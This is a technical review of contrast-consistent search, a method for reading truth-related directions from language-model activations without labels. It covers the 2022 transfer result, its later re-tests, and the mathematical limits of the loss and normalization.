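# Transfer of contrast-consistent search probes across datasets: the 2022 result and its re-tests

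## The method and the transfer result of December 2022

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a small classifier to read yes-or-no answers from the numbers a language model computes while processing a text. The training uses no correct answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues, from UC Berkeley and Peking University, introduced the method in December 2022 in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. They tested transfer by training a CCS classifier on one dataset, such as product reviews, and applying it to others on quite different subjects. It was often about as accurate as a classifier trained on the new dataset itself.

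They took this as a sign that language models may use a single representation of truth across tasks, and that CCS may roughly find it. Even if the classifiers do transfer, that does not settle whether transfer reveals anything about truth.

A model trained to imitate human text also learns human mistakes, and a model trained to get high ratings from people may produce errors they cannot detect. A classifier trained on human labels has the same weakness. Burns and colleagues therefore based their method on a property of truth that can be used without labels, which is that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear-cut question.

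### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. By default, Burns and colleagues keep one vector per text, taken from the last token in the last layer. This vector depends on the whole text.

A linear probe turns such a vector into a prediction. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

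p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the activation vector of text x, θ is the vector of weights (the probe's direction), b is the constant and σ is the sigmoid. Two probes with the same direction rank texts in the same order, even if their constants differ.

The usual way to find θ is logistic regression on examples with known answers, which gives a labelled probe. If a labelled probe works, the activations contain the answer in a form that a weighted sum can extract. CCS also requires this, since it can find a direction that separates true from false only if one exists in the activations.

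### Training a probe without answers

CCS uses two versions of each question, each followed by a different answer. If the question is whether the sentiment of the review "I loved this movie." is positive or negative, one version ends with "positive" and the other with "negative". The two texts form a contrast pair, x+ and x−. CCS uses the fact that exactly one of them is right, but has no information about which.

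The activations of x+ and x− differ partly because the texts end in different words and partly because one text is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth is of interest. To take out the effect of the word, CCS averages the activations of all the x+ texts in the dataset and subtracts that average, μ+, from each of them. It subtracts μ− from the x− texts in the same way. The two groups now have the same centre, so the final word no longer splits them into two clusters. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the vectors, but consider that less essential.)

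A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, and training adjusts θ and b to make two quantities small:

consistency loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²

confidence loss = min(p(x+), p(x−))²

Suppose a half-trained probe gives p(x+) = 0.9 and p(x−) = 0.2. The two should sum to 1 but sum to 1.1, so the consistency loss is 0.1², or 0.01. The smaller value is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2², or 0.04. Training lowers the sum of the two losses, averaged over all contrast pairs.

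Minimizing either loss alone can produce a useless probe. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text has no consistency loss but a confidence loss of 0.25. A probe that outputs 0 for every text has no confidence loss but a consistency loss of 1.

CCS answers a question by averaging two estimates of the same probability. In the example, the probability of "positive" (the "yes" of this pair) is 0.9 when estimated directly as p(x+) and 0.8 when estimated indirectly as 1 − p(x−). The average is 0.85, which is above 0.5, so CCS answers "positive".

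Burns and colleagues run the optimization ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, which again requires no labels. Repeating the optimization helps because, according to EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, CCS is highly variable across runs, datasets and models, so finding a good probe may take many trials.

### The open sign

Neither loss uses the correct answers, so training cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". Replacing θ and b with their negatives turns every probability p into 1 − p. In the example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "positive" to "negative". The consistency loss stays at 0.01. The confidence loss drops from 0.04 to 0.01, but this difference shrinks to zero as the sum of the two probabilities approaches one.

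Burns and colleagues make this sign choice when they score the probe, by computing its accuracy on a given test set under both labellings and reporting the higher one. This rule uses one bit of information from the correct answers and prevents any CCS score from falling below 50%. Coin-flipping on 400 questions would average about 52% under it. The 2023 re-tests found that an untrained probe with a random direction can score well above that.

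The rule applies to each test set separately, so a transferred direction that pointed towards truth on film reviews and towards falsehood on textual inference would score well on both.

The paper describes a way to tell which side of the probe means "false", though its experiments do not use it. If the probe tracks truth and puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other is false. Joining them with "and" therefore gives a false statement, and the side where the probe puts that statement is the "false" side. This works only if the model handles "and" correctly. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, a 2023 workshop paper.

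### The transfer experiment

Burns and colleagues used six language models. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output. GPT-J predicts text one token at a time, as chatbots do. RoBERTa and DeBERTa only encode text. The ten datasets cover six kinds of task:

| Task | Datasets | The two answers to choose between |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | IMDB, Amazon | "negative" and "positive" |
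| Topic of a text | AG News, DBpedia-14 | the right topic and a random wrong one, usually as "choice 1" and "choice 2" |
| Inference from a text | RTE, QNLI | "yes" and "no" |
| Completing a story or causal link | COPA, Story-Cloze | two candidate sentences |
| Question answering | BoolQ | "yes" and "no" |
| Physical common sense | PIQA | two full-sentence solutions |

The researchers drew 1,000 examples from each dataset, except for COPA, which has only 500. They balanced the examples so that each answer was right half the time, and put 60% into a training set and 40% into a test set. They phrased each dataset in about nine prompts and averaged the results. Then they trained a separate CCS probe on each dataset and tested each probe on all ten, which gives a ten-by-ten grid of accuracies for each model. The diagonal holds the no-transfer accuracy, and the other ninety cells hold the transfer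 accuracy.

A probe with high accuracy on one dataset might rely on a quirk of that dataset, such as which of the two answer words is more often right. Such a probe would be useless on a dataset with different answer words, so successful transfer from "positive" and "negative" to "yes" and "no" is evidence against this explanation.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it rules out only a narrow alternative explanation. Other properties also separate right from wrong answers in all ten datasets. The right answer is usually the more plausible continuation of the text. It is also the answer a typical human annotator would give, which almost never differs from the truth on these datasets. A probe for either property would transfer just as well.

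Burns and colleagues tested a related explanation, that CCS merely recovers what the model was about to output. They first used a DeBERTa model without its usual labelled fine-tuning and put the answer word in the middle of the text, so that the output at the last token should carry little information. CCS still reached 93.7% on Amazon reviews, against 71.6% for the model's outputs. They also placed a string of absurd questions and answers before each prompt. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They note that correct answers in the prefix had a similar effect, so the prefix may have been unfamiliar input rather than a prompt for wrong answers. These checks make it unlikely that CCS only copies outputs, but they do not test what a probe tracks after transfer to another dataset, or address the human-annotator reading.

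### The numbers

Training on Amazon reviews gave an average transfer accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 71.2% without transfer. Burns and colleagues describe this as transfer outperforming no transfer, and speculate that right and wrong answers differ more sharply inside the model when the task is easy.

The gain of 0.6 percentage points is too small to support that conclusion. The test sets together hold 3,800 distinct examples, from which the paper's appendix derives an upper bound on the standard error of an average accuracy of 1/(2√3800), or about 0.8 percentage points. The result does support the claim that a probe trained on Amazon reviews did about as well across the datasets as probes trained on each of them, which is still striking for a method that uses no labels.

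Amazon is also just one row of the grid, and the authors chose it to illustrate how well simple tasks transfer. They don't say whether the 71.8% includes the Amazon test set itself, which is easy, with the DeBERTa probe scoring about 94% on it. For the whole grid, they claim only that transfer accuracy is competitive with no-transfer accuracy "in the majority of datasets".

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also reports that different training sets often lead to similar transfer accuracy. For example, probes trained on IMDB, a sentiment dataset, transfer about as well as probes trained on DBpedia, a topic dataset. This is the paper's basis for saying that CCS finds a "functionally similar direction" in both. Similar accuracy is weak evidence for that, because two probes that are each right on 75% of the questions can disagree on as many as half of them.

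The averages also cover very different models. In the table below, "prompting" means asking a model directly and adjusting the cut-off so that the model gives each answer equally often. All figures are percentages from Burns and colleagues, averaged over the ten datasets.

| Model | Prompting | CCS, one probe per dataset | CCS, one probe for all ten | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 84.8 | 89.8 |
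| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 86.1 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 84.8 | 90.5 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 72.7 | 84.6 |
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 60.1 | 79.8 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 78.1 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 83.7 |

A single probe trained on all ten datasets does as well as ten separate probes (71.5% against 71.2%), which is consistent with a shared direction. This does not prove that one exists, because activation vectors have enough dimensions for one θ to be the sum of ten unrelated directions, each of which matters only on its own dataset. A probe trained on one dataset could not succeed on the others in that way, so the transfer grid is a stronger test.

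The labelled probes reach 83.7%, which is the ceiling for this comparison. CCS scores about 12 points lower with or without transfer, so the direction it finds at best approximates the one that most cleanly separates right from wrong answers.

### What carries over, and in which models

When they tested transfer, Burns and colleagues normalized the activations separately for each dataset. A probe from Amazon reviews, applied to RTE, therefore works on activations from which the RTE averages have already gone. A little algebra shows how much this does. CCS picks the x+ answer whenever p(x+) is larger than p(x−). The sigmoid always increases and b is the same for both texts, so (leaving the rescaling aside) this happens exactly when

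θ·(φ(x+) − φ(x−)) > θ·(μ+ − μ−)

The constant b no longer appears. The right-hand side is the threshold, computed from the averages of the new dataset. The average is a good threshold when the answers are balanced.

The target dataset thus supplies the threshold and, through the scoring rule, the sign. Only the line along which θ lies comes from the training dataset. Transfer in this experiment means that a direction learned on one task sorts a balanced batch of unlabelled questions from another task into two groups that match right and wrong fairly well. It does not mean that the probe could judge a single new statement without such a batch.

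*Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list of faults in the released code, adds that the code normalizes the data before splitting it, so the test examples contribute to the averages subtracted from them. This is bad practice, but it leaks no correct answers and matters much less than the separate threshold for each dataset.

The choice of models also limits the result. The paper's main figure shows the grids for UnifiedQA, T0 and DeBERTa, the three models on which CCS scores highest without transfer. The grids for the other models are in an appendix. All three models in the main figure had been trained on labelled tasks. UnifiedQA had trained on question-answering datasets, including BoolQ. The authors had fine-tuned DeBERTa on MNLI, a large collection of inference problems. T0 had trained on all of the ten datasets except RTE and had seen some of the test examples, so the authors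 leave it out of their averages.

Labelled training on many tasks may have led these three models to compute something like "this is the correct answer" in one common form. That would explain the transfer, so the main figure is poor evidence about models trained only to predict text. But labelled fine-tuning is not enough by itself for CCS to work well, since CCS reached only 62.1% on RoBERTa, which had the same MNLI training as DeBERTa.

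GPT-J, the only one of the six models built like today's chatbots, did no better, at 61.7%. When accuracy without transfer is that low, a probe can match it on a new dataset and still be only modestly better than guessing. Probes trained with labels reach 78.1% on GPT-J and 79.8% on RoBERTa, so the activations seem to contain the answers in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but CCS mostly misses them.

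### Two conclusions

Burns and colleagues report the experiment under the heading "CCS Finds a Task-Agnostic Representation of Truth". In the text, they conclude more cautiously that models may have a task-agnostic representation *related to* what is true, and that CCS may approximately find this representation even when its training data come from a single task.

A model might have a general representation of truth that CCS fails to find. The gap between CCS and labelled probes on GPT-J is consistent with this, but those probes were trained on each dataset separately, so they do not show a general representation either. CCS might instead find a direction that transfers between tasks but tracks some other property that correct answers share. The 2022 transfer results cannot rule this out, because all the test questions come from ordinary datasets in which the true answer is also the plausible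 and expected one.

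## The 2023 re-tests on the original datasets

In March 2023 the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger published *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a re-test of CCS, on the forum LessWrong. His results show how much of the accuracy comes from training the probe, and whether the direction that CCS finds is the only good one. Like the results of Burns and colleagues, they can't separate truth from plausibility, because he used the same kinds of questions.

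Roger worked with UnifiedQA, which had given the best CCS results, and with GPT-J, which is closer to today's chatbots. He ran every experiment with ten random seeds (different starting points for training). For each model, he kept only the datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy.

This filter is reasonable, because CCS can only find an answer that the activations contain. But it leaves out the hard cases, so the results cover CCS only under favourable conditions. Labelled probes averaged 78.1% on GPT-J in 2022, so several of the ten datasets must drop out for that model.

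Under those conditions, one CCS probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as a separate probe for each. Roger concluded that CCS finds a property the datasets share, rather than an unrelated quirk of each one. Like the similar result in the 2022 paper, this is not proof by itself, but together with the transfer grid it makes a shared property the more likely explanation.

That property may not be what the model believes. In his reply to the post, Burns agreed that nobody knew whether it was, and said he doubted that current models have "beliefs" in any deep sense.

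### What an untrained probe scores

CCS training starts from a random direction. Roger also scored such directions without training them at all, which gives a random-probe baseline.

If a direction has accuracy a, its reverse has accuracy 1 − a. A random draw is equally likely to produce either, so random directions average 50%. But the 2022 scoring rule counts 30% accuracy as 70%, and under that rule random directions averaged 75% on some of the easy datasets.

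Random directions gained 25 points from the sign choice, whereas coin-flipping on 400 questions would gain only about 2. The accuracy of coin-flipping has a standard deviation of 0.5/√400, or 2.5 points, and its average distance from 50% is about 0.8 times that.

This is because coin flips are independent of each other, while a direction treats similar contrast pairs alike. If right and wrong answers differ mainly along one axis of the activations, almost any direction will lean slightly towards one end of that axis, and so will get most questions right or most of them wrong.

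A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let the difference between the two activations in each pair be a fixed step along one axis, forwards or backwards depending on which answer is right, plus noise spread evenly over very many dimensions. After the sign choice, random directions then have an average accuracy of

1/2 + arctan(r)/π

where r² is the variance along the axis divided by the total variance of the noise. This gives 75% when r is 1. In other words, the contrast between right and wrong would have to make up about half of all the variation among the pairs. Real activations are messier, but a baseline of 75% does suggest that the contrast is very prominent on these datasets.

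Burns agreed that this was further evidence that accurate directions can be easy to find. He doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, since UnifiedQA was trained on question answering and datasets such as IMDB are easy. He also objected to Roger's remark that CCS beats random probes "but not by a huge margin", because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate fivefold, from 25% to 5%.

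*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) suggests that both were partly right. It included random probes in a comparison on five of the original datasets: IMDB, Amazon, BoolQ, RTE and AG News. The figures are average accuracies in percent, without transfer. The "PCA" column is for a simpler method discussed below.

| Model | Random probe | CCS | PCA | Labelled probe |
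|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 64 | 69 | 74 | 88 |
| UnifiedQA, decoder | 63 | 83 | 75 | 91 |
| DeBERTa | 73 | 77 | 86 | 91 |
| GPT-Neo | 56 | 55 | 57 | 76 |
| Average | 64 | 71 | 73 | 87 |

Random probes score well below 75% on most of these models, as Burns expected. But CCS scores only 7 points higher on average, so random probes achieve two thirds of its improvement over 50%. On GPT-Neo, which predicts text one token at a time like GPT-J, training the probe brings no gain. On AG News, CCS stays below 60% with every model while labelled probes reach at least 94%, so CCS can fail even on a dataset that passes Roger's 90% filter.

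The random baseline matters for transfer too. A random direction has no training dataset, so its accuracy on any dataset is, in a sense, transfer accuracy. Burns and colleagues compared the 71.8% accuracy of probes trained on Amazon reviews with accuracy without transfer, not with the accuracy of untrained probes, although part of that 71.8% would have been there without any training.

Choosing the sign once, on the training dataset, and keeping it for all the others would be a stricter test. A direction that reverses its meaning on a new dataset would then score below 50% there.

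### Many directions or many features

Roger next tested whether the CCS direction is unique. He trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, requiring each one's direction to be perpendicular to those of all the earlier probes. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI had suggested the idea. For UnifiedQA, with probes trained on all the datasets together, accuracy was 92% for the first probe and 91% for the second, and it declined only slightly over the whole series.

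At least 20 perpendicular directions separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well, and combinations of them often work too. Picking one of the 20 directions takes a little over 4 bits of information, but picking a combination takes 20 bits if each direction can be in or out. When Burns presented the 2022 paper, he hoped that a model would have only a few truth-like features and that a few extra bits would identify its beliefs among them. Roger thought the experiment was evidence against this.

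On a dataset where CCS works well, however, runs with different seeds found similar directions rather than random ones. Fry and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.78 between separate CCS runs and 0.02 between CCS and random directions.

Burns replied that he had never claimed the direction was unique, and that 20 directions need not mean 20 features. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with a thousand dimensions, many different planes can separate them. He wanted to know whether the directions are functionally different, meaning that they sort the same questions differently.

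An example from the comments shows that orthogonal probes can use the same information. Suppose every true text is at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate alone then classifies the texts perfectly. The coordinates are perpendicular, but they all carry the same information. Roger had described his orthogonal probes as using completely different information, but this does not follow from their being orthogonal.

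Fry and colleagues corrected a detail of the cluster picture. They plotted the activations of a T5 model on BoolQ and found that the boundary where CCS outputs 0.5 does not cleanly separate true texts from false ones. It doesn't have to, because CCS only compares the two texts in a pair. The relevant clusters are formed by the differences between the activations of the two texts, and the argument about many separating planes applies equally to them.

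In another experiment, Roger subtracted the average activation of the false texts from that of the true ones, and removed this mean-difference direction from all activations. The accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes then dropped to about 50%, whereas removing the CCS direction had lowered accuracy by only a percentage point. Roger inferred that a single direction holds all the information about truth that a linear probe can use, and that CCS does not find that direction. Burns agreed that CCS does not find it, but thought the result suggested that there is "functionally one" truth-like feature.

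The experiment can't support that conclusion, because it would give much the same result if there were two features. Let t be +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, and suppose that the model computes two separate indicators of truth:

t + e₁ and t + e₂

The errors e₁ and e₂ are independent, so the indicators are wrong on different questions. The mean difference lies along (1, 1). Removing it leaves only the difference between the two indicators, e₁ − e₂, which does not contain t. A commenter showed the same effect with simulated data. Roger accepted that the effect is not specific to neural networks, but noted that removing the mean difference can fail on datasets with outliers.

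A direct test would count how often the 20 probes give the same answer to the same question, but Roger reported their accuracies instead. The count would not help much on these datasets, because a probe that is right 92% of the time and one that is right 91% of the time can differ on at most 17% of the questions. To find out whether the probes track different things, researchers need questions whose true answer differs from the one that seems plausible or that most people believe.

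### Accurate answers from inconsistent probabilities

Roger also checked whether the probabilities from a CCS probe stay consistent and confident on questions outside its training set. For comparison he used a probe that ignores its input and always outputs the same probability p. The loss of such a probe is

p² + (2p − 1)²

which is smallest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.2. CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than that on test questions. They often rated both versions of a question as true, or both as false.

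A CCS probe can answer correctly even when its loss is high. If a probe assigns 0.95 to the right answer and 0.85 to the wrong one, its loss is about 1.36, nearly seven times that of the constant guess, but CCS still picks the right answer because it has the higher score. Fry and colleagues found a similar mismatch on BoolQ. The CCS outputs for UnifiedQA's decoder clustered around 0.5, yet accuracy was 98%. The outputs for its encoder were far more confident, but accuracy was only 52%. CCS outputs are therefore poor estimates of probability, even when the probe's answers are good.

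Burns confirmed that the histogram in the 2022 paper, which shows neatly separated probabilities, came from training data, but he didn't think this mattered much. He regarded CCS as a way of clustering questions, and since it needs no labels, one can always train it on the questions one wants answered. He wrote that the method's ability to transfer was "of secondary importance".

This position is fair for someone who wants to use CCS, but it does not support the claim about a task-agnostic representation of truth. A probe trained anew on each set of questions could rely on a different property each time, and transfer was the main evidence against this possibility.

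### Text after the answer

CCS reads the activation at the last token, which in the 2022 experiments was normally part of the answer. Roger added words after the answer. If the probe detects whether a statement is true, a few extra words should not affect it.

UnifiedQA passed this test, but GPT-J did not always. Adding a full stop made no difference, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much worse on the last layer. The drop was smaller eight layers earlier. Roger suggested that the last layer of a text-predicting model mostly keeps information useful for predicting the next token, which may no longer include whether the preceding statement was true. But labelled probes on the last layer did as well as before, so the answer was still in the activations, and this cannot be the whole explanation for why CCS failed to find it.

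Bashkansky and colleagues also investigated why CCS does poorly on models that predict one token at a time, and improved its performance on them, following earlier work by Belrose and Alex Mallen. CCS can still do well on such models with some datasets. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS on a middle layer of Llama-2-7B, a text-predicting model that Meta released in 2023, with 30 seeds per dataset. It averaged 93% on Amazon and 87% on IMDB, both at the answer and at a full stop after it. However, it averaged only 54% on RTE, and on COPA 59% at the answer and 48% at the full stop. Even with a better model and layer, success depends heavily on the dataset.

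### The work done by contrast pairs

The 2022 results themselves raise doubts about how much logical consistency contributes to CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues tried principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction along which vectors vary most, on the normalized differences φ(x+) − φ(x−). They answered each question according to whether its difference fell above or below zero along that direction. Average accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

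PCA has no rule about opposites, but on contrast pairs it ends up with something close to one. Let s+ and s− be the scores of the two texts along some direction. Normalization has made both averages zero, so the variance that PCA maximizes is

E[(s+ − s−)²] = E[(s+)²] + E[(s−)²] − 2E[s+ s−]

The first two terms resemble the confidence loss because they are large when the scores are far from zero. The last term resembles the consistency loss because it adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs.

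Fry and colleagues concluded that CCS succeeds because of the contrast pairs, not the particular loss. In their comparison, PCA did slightly better than CCS. They also devised their own loss, which reached 76%, though they used labels to tune it.

Schouten and Bloem tested the parts of the CCS loss separately on five datasets where CCS works well. They used a symmetric version of the confidence loss, which is small when either probability is near 0 or near 1. On Amazon reviews, this loss alone gave 94% accuracy, the full loss 93%, and the consistency loss alone 67%. Consistency helped more on IMDB, where the confidence loss alone gave 81% and both together gave 87%. Still, the consistency loss, which is the part of the training that expresses the logic of truth, is not what makes CCS accurate.

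The choice of method does matter in some settings. At the full stop after the answer, PCA fell to 53% on Amazon while CCS stayed at 93%. The second principal component scored 92%, so the direction was still present, but the pairs differed more in some other respect, and the first component captured that larger difference.

CCS can make the same kind of mistake. Schouten and Bloem examined COPA, where the task is to choose the more likely cause or effect of an event, using a method that ranks directions by how strongly the two texts of a pair contrast. The top direction tracked sentiment, separating unpleasant outcomes such as "His guests went hungry" from pleasant ones such as "His guests were gracious". The second direction gave the right answer 70% of the time, slightly more often than the best of the 30 CCS runs.

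This fits the conclusion of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues that CCS seems to find the most prominent feature rather than knowledge. They also proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss. If the two answers in a pair differ along a similar direction in many datasets, then any method that finds the largest difference on one dataset should do reasonably well on the next. Transfer would then reflect how the model represents these pairs, and would not show that the consistency loss had singled out truth.

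### When one answer is usually right

CCS also depends on balanced answers. All the 2022 datasets had them, but balancing a dataset requires labels. In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, Angsten and Hays (2023) explained why balance matters and tested the method on imbalanced data.

The normalization causes the problem. Suppose that true texts score +1 along some direction and false texts −1, and that "yes" is right for 90% of the questions. The "yes" texts then average 0.8 and the "no" texts −0.8. Subtracting these averages removes the difference between the two words, as intended, but also most of the difference in truth. The gap between the two texts shrinks from 2 to 0.4 where "yes" is right, so a little noise is enough to reverse it, and grows to 3.6 where "no" is right. If "yes" were always right, the subtraction would remove the difference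 in truth entirely.

In practice, CCS tolerated moderate imbalance. Its performance became considerably worse once the split reached 20 to 80 on IMDB and 10 to 90 on RTE. On IMDB, both accuracy and AUROC fell. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one. A badly placed threshold would leave AUROC almost unchanged, so imbalance seems to harm the probe's direction as well as its threshold.

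Angsten and Hays give the example of asking whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic for humanity, where the answer should nearly always be "no". A probe trained on another dataset would have the same problem, even if its direction were good, because the threshold comes from the averages of the new questions. Keeping the old averages does not solve this when the answer words have changed, say from "positive" and "negative" to "yes" and "no". The 2022 transfer results therefore apply only to target datasets that are balanced, whether deliberately or roughly by chance.

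## Tests of CCS on new statements, negations and distracting features

In the 2022 datasets, the true answer is nearly always also the plausible one. Simple factual statements and their negations can separate truth from plausibility. For example, "Paris is not in Japan" is true, but few people would write it. From mid-2023, researchers trained CCS on statements like these and got very different results.

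### Low loss at chance accuracy

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained CCS on LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta. Each contrast pair was a statement and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Training minimized the loss well. It fell to between 0.003 and 0.013 in the runs they describe in detail, whereas a probe that ignores its input can get no lower than 0.2. But accuracy was only 50% to 57%, and the sign choice already guarantees at least 50%.

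In the fourth-last layer, the probe's average output was 0.99 for statements without "not" and 0.01 for statements with it. Every pair contains one of each, so a probe that detects negation is consistent and confident. About half the statements of each kind are true, so detecting negation doesn't help separate true statements from false ones. In the eighth-last layer, the averages were 0.39 and 0.60. The probe reached a low loss there in some other way, but its accuracy was still 50%.

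Normalization gives the groups with and without "not" equal averages, which should have removed the effect of the word. A linear probe, the kind used in 2022, then has little left to separate the groups by. However, the detailed results come from a neural network with a hidden layer of 100 units, which can still use differences in the shape of the groups' distributions. Levinstein and Herrmann got similar accuracy with a variety of methods and settings, so the choice of network is probably not the whole reason for the failure. Detecting negation may still be a shortcut that works mainly for the network.

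In a better-known result from the same paper, labelled probes scored 81% to 83% on science statements but 37% to 41% on negated ones. Adding negated company statements and the plain versions of the test statements to the training data raised the score on negated science statements to between 53% and 60%. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) attributes the failure on negations to CCS as well, but Levinstein and Herrmann trained their CCS probes on pairs that each included a negation, so they did not test whether CCS transfers from plain statements to negated ones.

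They also argue that consistency cannot identify truth even in principle. Suppose a probe tracks what most people believe. If most people believe a statement, most people disbelieve its negation, so the probe can give one of them 1 and the other 0, with no loss at all. Combinations of truth with another property P, such as "true and commonly believed", fit the rule too, because for any statement x

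Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

### Transfer between factual statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) got much better results from LLaMA-13B, a smaller model of the same family. They wrote short, unambiguous statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. For CCS, they paired city statements with their negations, and "larger than" statements with "smaller than" ones.

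*The Geometry of Truth* compared CCS with two kinds of probe trained on labelled data: logistic regression and mass-mean probes, whose direction runs from the average activation of false statements to that of true ones. When the probes were trained on statements about cities and their negations, accuracy averaged over the test sets was 84% for CCS, 86% for mass-mean probes and 73% for logistic regression. With every method, probes trained only on number comparisons were at least 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translation.

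CCS transfers better than logistic regression, which is odd because CCS uses no labels. Marks and Tegmark point out a weakness of logistic regression that may explain this. If the direction for an irrelevant feature overlaps with the direction for truth, logistic regression learns a direction tilted away from the truth direction to cancel the overlap. The tilt improves accuracy on the training data but can reduce it on a dataset where the irrelevant feature behaves differently.

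This is better evidence for transfer than the 2022 grids for two reasons. First, LLaMA-13B was trained only to predict text, so labelled fine-tuning on many tasks cannot explain the result. Second, the probes classified single statements rather than pairs, although Marks and Tegmark still subtracted each dataset's average activation.

It is unclear why CCS worked for Marks and Tegmark but not for Levinstein and Herrmann. Marks and Tegmark used linear probes, cleaner statements, and activations from layer 12 instead of the last few layers. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time.

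Marks and Tegmark also used the statements to test the role of plausibility. They trained labelled probes to tell likely text from unlikely text, using passages that ended in either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. These probes did better than chance on plain city statements, where true statements are also more likely text, but poorly overall. They did especially badly on negations, where true statements tend to be less likely than false ones. So the activations contain information about truth beyond how plausible the text is. But Marks and Tegmark say their uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe.

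To test whether the model uses these directions, they then showed LLaMA-13B five statements about Spanish words, each marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by a sixth for the model to judge. While the model read the sixth, they added a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations at the statement's last word and full stop, or subtracted it. The table gives the probability of the wrong verdict minus that of the right one, so a positive number means the intervention reversed the model's judgement on average.

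| Direction | Training statements | False statements | True statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.45 | −0.55 |
| Logistic regression | Cities | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression | Cities and negations | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Mass-mean | Cities | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Mass-mean | Cities and negations | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| CCS | Cities and negations | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Adding negations to the training data made both kinds of labelled direction more effective. Intervening along the CCS direction, learned from cities, also reversed the model's true/false judgments on Spanish words, an effect that accuracy on a new dataset could not have shown. The best strength for making false statements look true was 46 for CCS and 15 for the mass-mean direction, where a strength of 1 changes the probe's output by the difference between the average false statement and the average true one. This suggests that the CCS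 direction overlaps with the one the model uses but is not very close to it.

### Directions that reverse on negations

Labelled probes trained on plain city statements do poorly on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark favour the explanation that the model represents truth and other features along different directions, and that some of those other features correlate with truth on one dataset but not on the next. One candidate is close association. Paris and France are closely associated, so on plain statements a probe that detects association can do as well as one that detects truth. On "Paris is not in France" it would fail, because the two are still associated but the statement is false.

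Suppose a probe mixes truth with association, so that its score is t + k·a. Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and a is +1 if the two things the statement mentions go together and −1 if they don't. On plain statements a equals t, so the score is (1 + k)t and the probe is always right. On negated statements a equals −t, so the score is (1 − k)t, and the probe gets every one wrong if k is above 1.

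CCS has some protection against this when its pairs consist of statements and their negations. If a statement has truth value t, it scores (1 + k)t. Its negation has the opposite truth value but the same association, so it scores (k − 1)t. The two scores add up to 2kt, and the consistency loss pushes their sum towards zero, so training should drive k towards zero. This protection may not be needed when truth is already prominent, since Schouten and Bloem got 98% on city statements with the confidence loss alone.

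The direction from false to true statements can reverse in real activations. In LLaMA-13B, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements are nearly opposite. A probe that detects whether the first number is bigger would be right about "larger than" statements and wrong about "smaller than" statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for plain and negated statements about cities are opposite in early layers, at right angles in later layers, and eventually the same. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first computes something like association and later something closer to truth.

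The 2022 scoring rule would hide such reversals. If a transferred probe were right about only 7% of the "smaller than" statements, the rule would flip its answers and give it a score of 93%. The probe would then seem to detect truth in both datasets, when it had actually detected whether the first number was bigger.

### Every classification fits the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, turned the doubt about consistency into a theorem. Take any rule h that gives each question a 1 or a 0, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

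p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h

The consistency loss is zero because the two outputs sum to 1, and the confidence loss is zero because one of them is 0. The probe's answer is the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), which equals h. So every way of sorting the questions into yes and no has a probe with zero loss, and minimising the loss cannot distinguish the correct one from the others.

A second theorem covers probes with outputs between 0 and 1. Replacing both outputs for a question with one minus their values reverses the probe's answer and, with a symmetric version of the confidence loss, leaves the total loss unchanged. Reversing the answers to a chosen set of questions can therefore turn an accurate probe into one for any other classification.

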